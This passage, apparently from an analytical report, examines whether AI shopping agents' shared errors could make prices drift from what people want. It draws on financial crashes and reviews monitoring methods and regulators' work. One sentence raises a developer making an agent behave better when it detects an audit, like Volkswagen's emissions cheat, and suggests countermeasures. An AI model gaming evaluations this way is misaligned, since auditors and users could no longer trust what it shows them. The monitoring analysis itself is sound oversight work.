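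In their second study, Khandani and Lo (2008) looked for traces of this in trading records. They ranked 1,500 US shares on five well-known measures, such as a company's earnings relative to its share price. Funds that used these measures would mostly hold shares near the top of the rankings and short those near the bottom. If the funds were closing their positions, trading should have been unusually heavy at both ends. The rankings never explained more than 5 per cent of the variation in trading between shares in the first half of 2007, but they explained over 10 per cent in early August.

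Portfolios based on the five measures recovered nearly all of that week's losses on the Friday, but many funds couldn't benefit fully because they had already sold. For example, a fund with $100 of its own money and positions worth $800 loses $24 if the positions fall 3 per cent. If it keeps all its positions and prices recover, it gets the $24 back. If it first cuts its positions to four times its remaining $76, the same recovery earns it only about $9, leaving it with about $85.

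The funds had become more vulnerable partly because their methods were popular. Before trading costs, the simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38 per cent a day in 1995 but only 0.15 per cent in 2006. Funds borrowed more to keep earning what investors expected. The same strategy had been largely unaffected in August 1998, when a crisis in bond markets ruined the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management.

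All this evidence is indirect, and Khandani and Lo call their explanation tentative. In 2007 they assumed that people at the funds knew what had happened, but a year later they thought that even those people might not have known all of it. This seems likely, because a fund knows its own formula but not how many others have bought the same shares. Similarly, the developer of a shopping agent has data on its own agent's orders but not on those of competing agents.

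### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented failure of automated trading took less than half an hour. It began when a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price, and the sale took 20 minutes. The company had made a similarly large sale before, using methods that also considered price and time, and had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

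*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC staffs, 2010) reconstructs that day's events for the US futures and securities regulators. It refers throughout to high-frequency traders, which are firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and hold little for long.

| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling. Shares have already fallen that day because of worries about European debt. |
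| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3 per cent. High-frequency traders, who have built up holdings of about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7 per cent. |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard stops trading in the E-mini for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon starts to rise. |
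| From about 2:45 | Many firms' systems have paused, leaving some individual shares with almost no buyers or sellers. |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling, while prices are rising quickly. |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices. |

At the worst point, the Dow Jones index had fallen nearly 1,000 points and US shares had lost about $1 trillion, according to CNNMoney (2010). A few shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Some firms had quoted these prices as placeholders because they had to offer a price even when they didn't want to trade.

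The program's rule made the fall worse because it treated trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. For example, if the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 20,000, the program sells 1,800, although nobody new wants to buy. Shopping agents that rely on sales ranks can make the same kind of mistake.

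But the program did less than half of the selling. Between 2:32 and 2:45 it sold about 35,000 contracts, out of over 80,000 sold by all traders who were reducing their holdings for longer than a few minutes. Traders who were adding to their holdings for that long bought only about 50,000, which left a gap of 30,000.

High-frequency traders could not have filled that gap. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade. The 16 accounts they classed as high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, on that day or the three days before. Traders who bought the cheap contracts and sold the corresponding shares filled most of the gap. Their trades kept the two markets' prices in line by spreading the fall to shares.

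Kirilenko and colleagues also compared changes in these accounts' holdings with changes in the price, second by second. As the price fell, the relationship was much the same as on the previous three days. That counts against the idea that high-frequency traders caused the crash by suddenly behaving differently. But Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2013) summarize an earlier version of the study as finding that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash by pulling out of the market.

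Their usual behavior may still have done harm, since a market can crash without any program malfunctioning. They sold their 2,000 contracts just as the price was falling fast, and they routinely trade moments before the price moves. On the three ordinary days, they placed 34 per cent of the orders that accepted a seller's asking price, but 58 per cent of those for the last 100 contracts before that price rose. Kirilenko and colleagues think they used their speed to take outdated offers from slower traders.

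### A false report from a trusted source

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within about three minutes, the S&P 500 fell from about 1,578 to 1,563, a loss of just under 1 per cent, or $136 billion, according to *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans* (Wang, Kisling and Lam, 2013). The index recovered within another three minutes. The Press Herald reported that oil prices fell and gold rose.

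Here, traders shared an input rather than a formula, so two funds with completely different methods would make the same mistake if both believed the AP. Less than a year earlier, the futurist Jamais Cascio had predicted that a fake story posted by hackers and spread by Twitter bots would cause a market crash (Gandel, 2013). It is unclear how much of the selling came from programs that read the news, since people also sell shares when they hear that the White House has been bombed.

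The mistake was easy to discover because the message never appeared on the AP's own news wire, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*. The agency announced at 1:12 p.m. that the message was false (Associated Press, 2013). By then the index had passed its lowest point, so some traders may have checked for themselves or doubted the story. A fake review of a kettle could mislead many shopping agents in the same way, but there would be no reporters covering the story to contradict it.

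### When similar programs improve prices

Programs that trade alike can also make prices more accurate. In *Rise of the Machines*, Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2014) studied a currency trading system that recorded whether a person or a computer placed each order. The system began admitting computers in 2003. By the end of 2007, they took part in nearly 60 per cent of euro-dollar trading and about 80 per cent of euro-yen trading.

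To find out how similar the programs' strategies were, the researchers checked how often computers traded with one another. If computers placed half of the orders on each side of the market and orders met at random, a quarter of trades would be between two computers. But if all the computers were trying to buy dollars at the same moment, they could trade only with people. Computers traded with each other less often than they would have if orders had met at random, which suggests that their strategies were highly correlated.

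Even so, computer trading reduced two kinds of pricing error. One is a mismatch between exchange rates. If a euro buys $1.40 and a dollar buys 115 yen, then a euro should buy 161 yen. If somebody offers 162, a trader can sell a euro for yen, change the yen into dollars, buy back the euro and keep almost a cent. Computer trading made such opportunities rarer, and Chaboud and colleagues found that the effect was larger when the programs' strategies were more alike. This makes sense because the correct rate is the same for every trader, so an error disappears sooner when many programs act on it at once.

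The other kind of error occurs when a price change in one moment helps predict the next, which shouldn't happen if prices already reflect all available information. Computer trading also reduced this error, but here the similarity of the strategies made no clear difference. In an earlier version of the study, Chaboud and colleagues found no evidence that computer trading made exchange rates more volatile, and some evidence that it made them slightly less volatile.

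The published version says that correlation did no damage "at least not on average". One exception came on 16 August 2007, a week after the hedge funds' losses. Many investors had borrowed yen at low interest rates to invest in other currencies, and that day they rushed to repay. The yen rose sharply against the dollar twice, and both times computers as a group were selling dollars aggressively while people's buy and sell orders nearly balanced. People then began to buy dollars. This partly reversed the rise because the market still had enough traders who disagreed with the programs and had the money to trade against them.

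*High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) separated lasting changes in stock prices from those that soon reversed. On average, high-frequency traders bought before lasting rises and traded against temporary pricing errors, even on the most volatile days. But their trades predicted prices only a few seconds ahead.

Crashes also didn't become steadily more common as programs placed more of the orders. Staff at the CFTC (2018) examined 2.2 billion futures trades from 2012 to 2017 and found no consistent increase in the frequency or size of sharp price movements. The share of orders placed by programs grew during much of that time, according to the CFTC (2019). These averages can hide a rare disaster, but they suggest that the flash crash was not typical of automated trading.

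### Less to discover, or less reason to look

Fast trading programs may help prices reflect what people already know but discourage people from finding out more. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, Weller (2018) measured how much of the price change around a company's earnings announcement happened beforehand. If $6 of a $10 rise in a share's price comes before the announcement, investors had worked out much of the news for themselves. Across almost 55,000 quarterly observations of US companies, a one-standard-deviation increase in algorithmic trading was associated with 9 to 13 per cent less information in prices before the announcement.

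A likely reason is that programs can detect someone buying based on careful research and push the price up before that person finishes, leaving less profit to pay for the research. The same could happen to product testing. If agents read every published review within minutes, good reviews will influence more purchases, but reviewers may earn too little to test the next product if their readers send agents instead of visiting the site.

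Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated well-informed traders run by algorithms that learned from their own profits and losses. Without communicating, the algorithms learned to trade cautiously on what they knew, which kept their profits above the competitive level and made prices less informative.

In some of the simulations, each algorithm learned that aggressive trading would provoke the others. In other simulations, where random trading made results noisy, the algorithms shared a flaw in how they learned. After a few unlucky losses, they abandoned aggressive strategies and seldom tried them again. A shopping agent that learns from returns could make a similar mistake. If the first three users to receive an unusual kettle send it back, the agent may stop buying that kettle and never find out that most people would have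 liked it.

Evidence on real traders who use language models is still limited. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examined ChatGPT outages and found that trading in US shares fell during them, especially in companies that had just been in the news. So some investors were already relying on one company's model enough for an outage to affect the market. The study also found early signs that trading with AI's help made prices more informative in the long run. It didn't measure whether the investors made the same mistakes, and the laboratory results described earlier are mixed.

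### Houses that had to be resold

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018. It used automated estimates to decide what to offer, made repairs and tried to sell each house within a few months. Zillow reported buying 9,680 houses and selling only 3,032 in the third quarter of 2021. It reduced the stated value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for, and it announced that it would close its house-buying business. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had proved much harder to forecast than the company had expected.

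Because Zillow relied on one forecasting system, a mistake about the direction of the market affected thousands of offers at once. But a buyer like this can lose money even if its errors are independent and average zero. Suppose every house is worth $300,000 and Zillow's offers are equally likely to be $15,000 too high or too low. Owners who know what their houses are worth accept only the high offers, so Zillow overpays by $15,000 for every house it buys, even though its average estimate is correct. Sellers who learn a shopping agent's habits could exploit it in the same way.

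Zillow bought well under 1 per cent of the houses sold in the US that quarter, so it probably had little effect on national prices. It discovered its mistake within months because it had to resell the houses. Someone whose agent buys the wrong toaster usually keeps it, so the agent's developer doesn't take a similar loss.

### Cars that start charging together

The British government expected correlated demand to cause a problem and acted before it became serious. Many electricity suppliers charge less at night, so it makes sense to set a home car charger to start when the cheaper rate begins. If a million 7-kilowatt chargers all do this, demand jumps by 7 gigawatts at once and the grid may struggle to respond, even though each charger is doing what its owner wants.

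The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 therefore require new home and workplace chargers to wait a random time of up to ten minutes before they start. The maximum can be raised to half an hour, and drivers can override the delay. With the random delay, demand in the example would rise by about 0.7 gigawatts a minute.

The delay works because drivers hardly care whether charging starts at midnight or at 12:07. It changes only the timing, and after ten minutes the million chargers still draw 7 gigawatts. Random delays could similarly stop shopping agents from all ordering concert tickets in the same second, but they wouldn't stop an agent from buying too many of one kind of headphones over a year.

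### One bidder for competing advertisers

Search engines sell advertising space through automatic auctions, and many advertisers hire agencies to bid on their behalf. Competing advertisers often use the same agency, so these auctions are probably the closest existing case to shoppers who share an agent.

Suppose a click is worth $5 to one hotel and $4 to another, the minimum price is $1, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. If the hotels bid separately, the first wins and pays $4. If one agency bids for both, it can enter a low bid for the second hotel, and the first wins and pays $1. The hotel that values the click more still gets it, but the price no longer reflects what the click is worth to the second hotel.

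Decarolis and Rovigatti (2021), in *From Mad Men to Maths Men*, looked for this effect in data on nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions. They used mergers between agencies to separate the effect of concentration from other changes. The average increase in concentration from these mergers reduced Google's revenue by about 11 per cent.

So prices can stop reflecting wants even if the shared buyer makes no mistakes about what its users want. An agent that made most purchases might get its users lower prices by threatening to take all their business elsewhere. Producers who judged demand by price alone would then underestimate how much people wanted the product. This matters less while agents, like people, mostly accept the listed price.

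### Why some errors last

The cases differ greatly in how long the errors lasted:

| Error | What exposed it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Shares fall after a false tweet | The AP and other news sources | A few minutes |
| Flash crash | Prices just before the crash, and what the companies were worth | About 20 minutes |
| Funds with similar formulas sell together | Other investors' estimates of what the shares were worth | About four days for the worst of it |
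| Zillow pays too much for houses | Resale prices | Months |
| An agent overrates headphones for people with different tastes | Possibly nothing | Until the agent changes or its users leave |

In the first three cases, traders returned because they could judge value by something other than the current price. During the flash crash, shares in America's largest companies fell 5 per cent in four minutes, and anyone who doubted that the companies had lost that much value could make money by buying. Exchanges could also identify the worst trades afterward, and that evening they agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40 p.m.

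That method would fail for headphones. Last month's sales couldn't reliably identify which of this month's orders were mistakes, because tastes may have changed or last month's sales may have contained the same error. And as with toasters, someone who suspects an error about taste can't profit by betting against it.

Short crashes also do less damage to production. During the 20 minutes from 2:40 p.m., over 98 per cent of the shares traded sold for within 10 per cent of their earlier price. Some people lost money, but no company closed a factory because its share price was briefly low. A manufacturer may well close one if it loses a third of its customers for a year. A fairly small error in demand can therefore matter more than a large but brief crash if it lasts long enough for producers to act on it.

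The contrast between shares and shopping has exceptions. Errors in share prices can last for months when they are hard to bet against, as with 3Com and Palm. Users can catch some shopping errors by comparing an agent that overpays for a flight with one that doesn't. As with returns, errors about fit are the hardest to correct.

Even where a right answer exists, someone with different information or a different strategy has to act on it. On 16 August 2007, for example, people bought the dollars that programs were selling. If one agent made most purchases, fewer such buyers would exist, and many of those who remained would be looking at sales ranks that the agent had helped create.

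Researchers could reconstruct the financial cases because exchanges keep unusually good records. Even so, US regulators took nearly five months to publish their full explanation of a crash that lasted 20 minutes. There is no comparable record of retail purchases across shops.

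## What monitoring could detect prices drifting from wants?

Even a record of every retail purchase wouldn't show whether prices had drifted from what people want, because it would contain only what the agents bought. Suppose agents ordered 600,000 pairs of headphones A and 400,000 pairs of headphones B. Perhaps 60 per cent of the users wanted A and every agent chose correctly. But sales and prices would be the same if only half the users wanted A and the model had a 60 per cent chance of picking A for any user, whatever that user wanted.

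Economists call this an *identification problem*. Different states of the world would produce the same data, so collecting more of it doesn't help. Economists can often learn about demand by watching how sales change with prices, but here that would show only how the agents respond to prices. If everybody buys through an agent, adding up the agents' willingness to pay produces what Reusens and colleagues call the "agentic market demand curve", which could be quite different from the users' own demand curve.

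*The Delegation Blind Spot* (Gupta, 2026) describes two customers whose agents book the same hotel, one wanting quiet and the other wanting to be near a meeting. The hotel is the best choice for both, so neither agent has made a mistake, but the booking platform can't tell whether to invest in soundproofing or in transport links. In a numerical version, agents behave identically for two types of customer, and a planned change would make one type worse off by 0.3 and the other better off by 0.5. Depending on the mix of customers, the average effect could be anywhere from −0.3 to +0.5, and a million more bookings wouldn't narrow that range.

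As Gupta notes, the same ambiguity can arise when people book for themselves. But their bookings at least show the platform that they preferred this hotel to the others, whereas an agent's booking may reflect only the agent's default.

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, describe a similar problem in taxation. If an AI agent decides how many hours somebody works, the government can see that a tax change reduced that person's income, but not whether working less was good for them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that asking people about their preferences, making agents' objectives public and giving auditors access could help provide the missing information. Those monitoring prices also have to collect evidence of what shoppers want that hasn't passed through the agent.

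### Consistent choices can still be the wrong ones

One check we might try is whether an agent's purchases are consistent with each other. The economist Sydney Afriat developed a standard way to do this. Suppose gum costs $1 a pack and a download costs $2, and an agent with $20 buys 4 packs and 8 downloads. The next week the two prices swap, and the agent buys 8 packs and 4 downloads. Each week it rejected the other week's basket, which would have cost only $16, so its choices contradict each other. The contradiction disappears if we count a basket as rejected only when it cost less than a certain fraction of what the agent spent. The largest fraction that works is *Afriat's index*, which here is 16/20, or 0.8. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

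Suppose an agent shops for Jack, who loves gum, but uses Meg's tastes. It buys him 2 packs of gum and 9 downloads when he wants 18 packs and 1 download. Whenever prices change, it adjusts its purchases exactly as Meg would. This agent also scores 1, although most of what it buys is wrong for Jack.

*Choice via AI* (2026), a theoretical model, treats matching a person's preferences and being internally consistent as separate conditions. An agent may become more consistent for reasons unrelated to its users. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a study of 20 leading models, found that more capable models had stronger preferences of their own and were less likely to choose in circles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. So shopping agents' Afriat scores, which measure consistency, will probably rise as models improve, whether or not the agents serve people better.

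Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, proves a similar result for choices that are partly random. In this model, an agent follows its user's preferences with some probability and its own preferences the rest of the time. Its choices pass the consistency test if the odds of choosing one product over another stay the same whatever else is available. An agent that always follows its user passes, but so does one that ignores its user completely.

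Failing this test is more informative. Suppose that, between headphones A and B, a user would choose A 80 per cent of the time and the model left to itself would choose A 20 per cent of the time. The agent follows the user half the time. Then the shop adds headphones C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own choices | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| Model's own choices | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| What the agent buys | 15% | 22.5% | 62.5% |

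Before C became available, the agent bought A and B equally often. Now it buys B one and a half times as often as A, a change that neither the user's tastes nor the model's would produce alone. With at least four products and enough combinations of them, an analyst can usually work out both sets of preferences from the agent's choices, but can't tell which set belongs to the user. An agent that follows its user 70 per cent of the time produces the same data as one that follows its user 30 per cent of the time if the two sets of tastes are swapped.

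Suleymanov shows that also observing the person's own choices removes this ambiguity. But the method depends on people passing the test themselves, and they often don't. For example, if a shop adds a near copy of A, the copy will take more customers from A than from B.

### Audits with invented shoppers

An auditor can avoid the identification problem by inventing shoppers and deciding what each one wants. The agent shops from a description of each shopper. The auditor then compares each purchase with the best product for that shopper and averages the errors to get the shared bias.

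To estimate the error correlation (ρ), the auditor needs several shoppers in each of many markets. Let m be the number of shoppers per market, V the variance of the markets' average errors and σ² the variance of individual errors. Rearranging the earlier formula for the variance of an average gives:

ρ = (mV/σ² − 1)/(m − 1)

In the headphone markets from earlier, the model favors one product or the other by 60 to 40. With 50 shoppers in each market and an individual error variance of 0.5, independent errors would give a V of 0.01. If the auditor finds 0.0198 instead, ρ is 0.02. Even a ρ this small makes a million buyers equivalent to about 50 independent ones.

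Anyone who can open accounts and pay for the purchases can run such an audit without the developer's help, and the mock shop ACES already provides much of what it needs. The main danger is that invented shoppers are easier to serve than real ones. Zhang and colleagues asked models to rank combinations of working hours and income. When they displayed a score for each option, the models' rankings matched the scores. The rankings agreed much less with the scores when the models were given a formula instead, and almost not at all when they were given only the underlying facts. An audit that spells out every preference will therefore overstate how well the agent serves real shoppers. It would be better to recruit real people, record some of their choices, and give the agent only what they would normally type.

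A developer could also make an agent behave better when it recognizes a test, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests. Auditors can reduce this risk by using ordinary consumer accounts and completing some of the purchases.

If an audit finds a bias, the next step is to find its cause. An agent that buys headphones too big for a cycle helmet may have misjudged their size, or it may have had the size right and given too little weight to fit. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) offers a way to separate these causes. It compares a model's beliefs with the preferences its choices imply, then divides the loss between factual errors and misaligned preferences. Better product data might correct the factual errors, but probably not the misaligned preferences.

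### Handing some purchases back

The most direct evidence would come from having users make a random sample of the delegated purchases themselves. For example, in one purchase out of 20, the agent could show the user the full range of products and ask them to choose. Because the sample is random, users want the same things on average whether they or the agent choose, so a large difference between what users buy and what the agent buys must come from who chose.

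How many purchases would this take? Suppose a product has 20 per cent of sales when people choose, and we want to detect a shift of 2 percentage points when agents choose. With p for the product's share and δ for the shift, each group needs about:

n = 16 × p(1 − p)/δ² = 16 × 0.2 × 0.8/0.02² = 6,400 purchases

The 16 comes from the convention of accepting a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wanting an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. These standards correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard deviations, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is 15.7, or roughly 16.

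| Shift in a 20 per cent share | Purchases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,024 |
| 2 points | 6,400 |
| 1 point | 25,600 |
| 0.5 points | 102,400 |

The groups don't have to be equal. If the agent hands back only one purchase in 20, the comparison needs roughly 67,000 delegated purchases, and about 3,400 people have to choose for themselves. This interrupts fewer users but takes longer. A shop with a million headphone orders a year would need about 17 years, because only about 4,000 of those orders would be delegated at today's rough rate of 0.4 per cent. The developer of a popular agent could finish much sooner because it has data on purchases from many shops.

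Testing many products makes false alarms more likely. With 100 unaffected products and a 5 per cent significance threshold, about five would appear to have shifted by chance. Keeping the risk of any false alarm across all 100 to about 5 per cent would raise the required sample from 6,400 purchases per group to about 15,000.

Some users will decline to choose and tell the agent to go ahead. The researchers should keep them in the sample, because people who can't be bothered to choose may have different tastes from people who can. But including them makes the measured effect smaller. If 40 per cent decline to choose, a 2-point shift will look like 1.2 points, and each group will need about 18,000 purchases to detect it.

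Users' choices don't always reflect what they want. People make mistakes, and somebody who expected to delegate may just pick the first product on the page. If people buy too much of an advertised brand and the agent doesn't, the experiment will find a difference even though the agent is right. Still, choices are good evidence compared with the alternatives. For about three quarters of the people in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, past choices conveyed their preferences to an AI agent at least as well as written instructions did.

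A similar experiment would work for chatbots that only give advice. If a chatbot shuffled its top suggestions for a random sample of shoppers, its developer could see how many people buy whatever comes first. That would help estimate how often AI advice changes a purchase.

### Updates and outages

When a developer replaces one version of a model with another, its users' tastes don't change overnight, so a sudden shift in what they buy is evidence that the two versions choose differently. Suppose that after an update, headphones A fall from 60 to 52 per cent of sales among users of the agent, and from 51 to 50 per cent among people who shop for themselves. The 1-point fall in the second group reflects anything that affected everybody, such as a price cut on a rival pair. Subtracting it from the 8-point fall among agent users suggests that the update reduced A's share in that group by 7 points.

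Comparing purchases before and after a model update requires no volunteers and hardly any new data, but it can't show which version was closer to what people want. It also misses any bias that both versions share. If the old and new models both favor product A by 10 points, purchases don't shift after the update, and the comparison doesn't detect the bias.

An outage comes closer to comparing agents with people, because some users shop for themselves until the agent is working again. The study of ChatGPT outages and share trading described earlier used such interruptions. But most shoppers can wait, and those who buy a kettle during a three-hour outage may be in a hurry or may care more than others about which kettle they get. A longer outage would give better evidence.

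Shops have the sales data, but only the developer knows exactly when it changed the model. If developers published the date of every update, outside researchers could run these comparisons.

### What would people pay?

The methods so far mostly concern quantities. To find the price that people's own wants would produce, we need to know how much they are willing to pay. Asking them directly is unreliable, because they don't have to pay the amount they state and may hope to influence the price.

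In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed a way to give people a reason to say truthfully how much they value something. You state the most you would pay for a kettle, and the researcher draws a price at random. If the price is at or below your figure, you buy the kettle at that price. Otherwise you don't buy it. Suppose the kettle is worth $30 to you. If you say $40 and the price is $35, you overpay by $5. If you say $20 and the price is $25, you miss a bargain. Your answer affects only whether you buy, not the price, so you can't do better than saying $30.

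With enough answers, researchers can draw the human demand curve. In the earlier market for course books, agents that couldn't tell students apart pushed the price to $9.75 and sales to 31 books. If the 40 students gave honest answers, their demand curve would cross the owners' supply curve at $8 and 24 books, so the divergence would be $1.75 and 7 books. Researchers would also have to estimate the supply curve, perhaps from how much sellers offered at different prices in the past.

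Carrying out every transaction would be expensive, but carrying out a few at random is enough as long as people know theirs might be chosen. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers did this in a study published in 2019. They offered people money to give up Facebook for a month and enforced the choices of a random few. In 2016 the median person wanted about $48 to do so.

A university or a statistics office could run such surveys without any data from AI companies. But people have to understand the rules. In a 2014 experiment by Timothy Cason and Charles Plott, participants had a card that the experimenters would buy back for exactly $2, and most still named a different price. People also know little about products they have never tried. Some will ask a chatbot what the kettle is worth, which would reintroduce the agent's errors into the measurement.

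AI companies may already be able to estimate willingness to pay from their agents' conversations with users. In *When Agents Shop for You*, a model's estimates tracked what invented shoppers were willing to pay almost dollar for dollar. Such estimates cost little to produce, but they depend on the agent's interpretation of its user, and the same data would help sellers charge each person as much as possible. An independent survey would avoid relying on the agent's interpretation, and publishing only totals would mostly prevent sellers from using the data to set individual prices.

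### Returns and overrides

In the earlier example of exchanges, headphones A and B both had a return rate of 10 per cent, so neither maker could tell that the agent favored A. A shop that sells both can tell by counting exchanges in each direction. There, 60,000 people swapped A for B and 40,000 swapped B for A, a difference of 20,000. If the shop knows that a fifth of people with the wrong pair exchange it, it can multiply the difference by five to find that the agent bought 100,000 too many pairs of A.

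But the shop has to get that fifth from another source, such as a survey of customers who kept their headphones. The calculation is also wrong if people who wanted B are more willing to return a parcel than people who wanted A.

Overrides, in which a user rejects the agent's choice before paying, should be more common because they take less effort. The developer can record the product the agent proposed and the one the user bought instead. But many users will never check the agent's choice, and those who do see only what the agent shows them, so overrides are most useful for catching obvious mistakes.

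Ratings of satisfaction with the agent are even weaker evidence. Ellis and Huang report that 82 per cent of participants delegated to the agent they expected to do at least as well as the alternative, but participants' expectations were often wrong.

### Which model placed the order?

All the comparisons between agents and people require telling the two apart. Agent orders are easy to identify when they are placed through OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol or Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, but most agent orders on Forter's network go through ordinary shop pages.

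Two other standards, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Web Bot Auth, which the internet company Cloudflare supports, let an agent prove its identity on those pages too. The agent signs each request with a secret key, and the shop checks the signature with the matching public key. This lets a shop verify, for example, that an order came from Muse and not from a program pretending to be it.

Agents that don't sign their requests are counted as human, which makes the bias look smaller than it is. If a tenth of supposedly human orders come from the same agents, a 10-point difference between agents and people will look like 9 points.

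Even when we know which agent placed an order, we don't know which model it used, so measuring concentration by model would require recording the model and its version for each order. A regulator could then use these records and an audit's estimates of ρ for each pair of models to calculate the effective number of independent buyers in a market. Neither shops nor developers can do this alone, because shops have the orders and developers know the models.

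Gupta proposes adding a "decision receipt", a record of the user's preferences that labels where each one came from. In an experiment with invented customers, Gupta tried to determine which of two future improvements the customers would value more. The agents' choices alone settled none of nine comparisons. Adding the models' reports of each customer's strongest preference settled three, while a simple program that copied the preferences straight from the input settled seven. So saving what the user entered is better than having the model summarize it.

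Real users state far fewer preferences than Gupta's users did. A receipt can't recover unstated preferences, but it could mark which preferences came from the user and which the agent assumed. If the agent assumed that the user liked A's looks in 90 per cent of headphone orders, that would be a good reason to run an audit.

### A simple indicator

We can combine the most useful measurements into one figure, the *misplaced share* (M). It estimates how much of a market's sales would go to different products if users chose for themselves:

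M = s × ½ × (sum of the differences between each product's share when agents choose and when users choose)

All differences count as positive. The ½ is there because each misplaced sale appears twice, as a gain for one product and a loss for another. In the headphone market, A gains 10 points and B loses 10, so the gap is 10 points. M then depends on the delegated share (s):

| Delegated share | 5-point gap | 10-point gap | 20-point gap |
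|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |

Records of agent orders give s, and comparing agents' purchases with those handed back to users gives the gap. Even if agents choose exactly as their users would, chance produces a gap, which can be large if there are many products. With 20 equally popular products and 6,400 purchases in each group, it averages about 3 points. Researchers can estimate this chance gap by randomly shuffling purchases between the two groups, and should subtract it from the measured gap.

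A misplaced share above 2 per cent for two consecutive quarters would be a reasonable cause for concern if an audit or a survey of willingness to pay confirms that the agents' purchases match people's wants less closely than people's own choices do. If a product that should have a fifth of the market lost the whole 2 per cent, its maker would lose a tenth of its sales, and two quarters is long enough for many companies to cut production. If one model places most of the agent orders, 1 per cent would deserve attention, because a single update could change all of that model's purchases at once.

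Setting the threshold takes judgment, and different markets may need different ones. M cannot exceed the delegated share, so a regulator can skip any market where agents place less than 1 per cent of orders. At present that probably excludes most markets, though perhaps not flights or laptops.

M leaves out the influence of AI advice on people who place their own orders. It also misses the effect of agents on sales rankings, which those people look at too. Where supply is limited, as with concert tickets, the error may show up mostly in the price, so a survey of what people are willing to pay would be the better guide.

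### What authorities monitor today

Financial authorities have done the most work on AI systems that act alike. The Financial Stability Board coordinates them internationally, and its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey with 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. Most respondents collected some data on AI use, but fewer than half did so every year and none did so more often. Only a few could monitor whether AI was making markets move together.

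According to the FSB, direct indicators of such correlations, such as a measure of how AI models interact, are "not currently available". It suggests substitutes, including:

- the number of institutions that use each widely used pre-trained model or source of training data
- statistical links between the use of AI and the volatility or correlation of asset prices
- how much autonomy AI models have in important markets

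Counting the institutions that use each model is the financial equivalent of recording which model placed each order. It measures the conditions for shared errors but not the errors themselves. Even the counting is difficult, because firms that modify a purchased model don't all report it the same way. The FSB found that some report it as the supplier's and others as their own. A shopping agent built on a rented model would raise the same question of whose model to record.

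The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey AI in British finance. In their 2024 survey, three companies accounted for 44 per cent of the outside model providers that firms named. In April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee called for a flexible and forward-looking approach to monitoring AI risks. Neither the survey nor the committee's call covers what people buy in shops.

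The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story, reports a call for financial firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must ask for human approval. Each request would leave a record of whether a person agreed with the agent. But these records would overrepresent risky decisions, so they couldn't replace handing randomly chosen purchase decisions back to people.

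*Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from Britain's consumer and competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), warns that agents may steer people toward products that are more profitable but suit them less well. The CMA tells businesses to monitor errors, bias, complaints and unintended outcomes. It also warns that people who delegate to agents for a long time may become worse at noticing when an agent departs from their preferences. If they do, complaints could fall even though agents were making as many errors as before, or more.

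In October the CMA, the FCA and two other regulators published a joint statement through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). It explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the regulators will work together (DRCF, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, 2026). In November the DRCF wrote to ministers, complaining that companies' engagement with regulators "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, *Latest Agentic Score*, 2026). A week later, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for companies developing agents for financial services.

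Neither the FSB's indicators nor the CMA's advice to businesses includes a comparison of what agents buy with what their users want, and the DRCF's summaries of its statement and letter don't mention one. Other authorities may have done more to measure this.

Regulators could start without waiting for the companies. Statistics offices in Britain and the US already ask households to keep diaries of what they buy. If the diaries also asked whether a person or an AI chose each item, regulators could roughly estimate the share of purchases delegated to AI in each broad category of goods and decide where a proper test is worth the cost.

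## Would more models or more human choice restore the signal?

If monitoring shows that one agent places most of the orders and misjudges what its users want, one remedy is for people to use different agents, though each person may have a good reason to use the same one.

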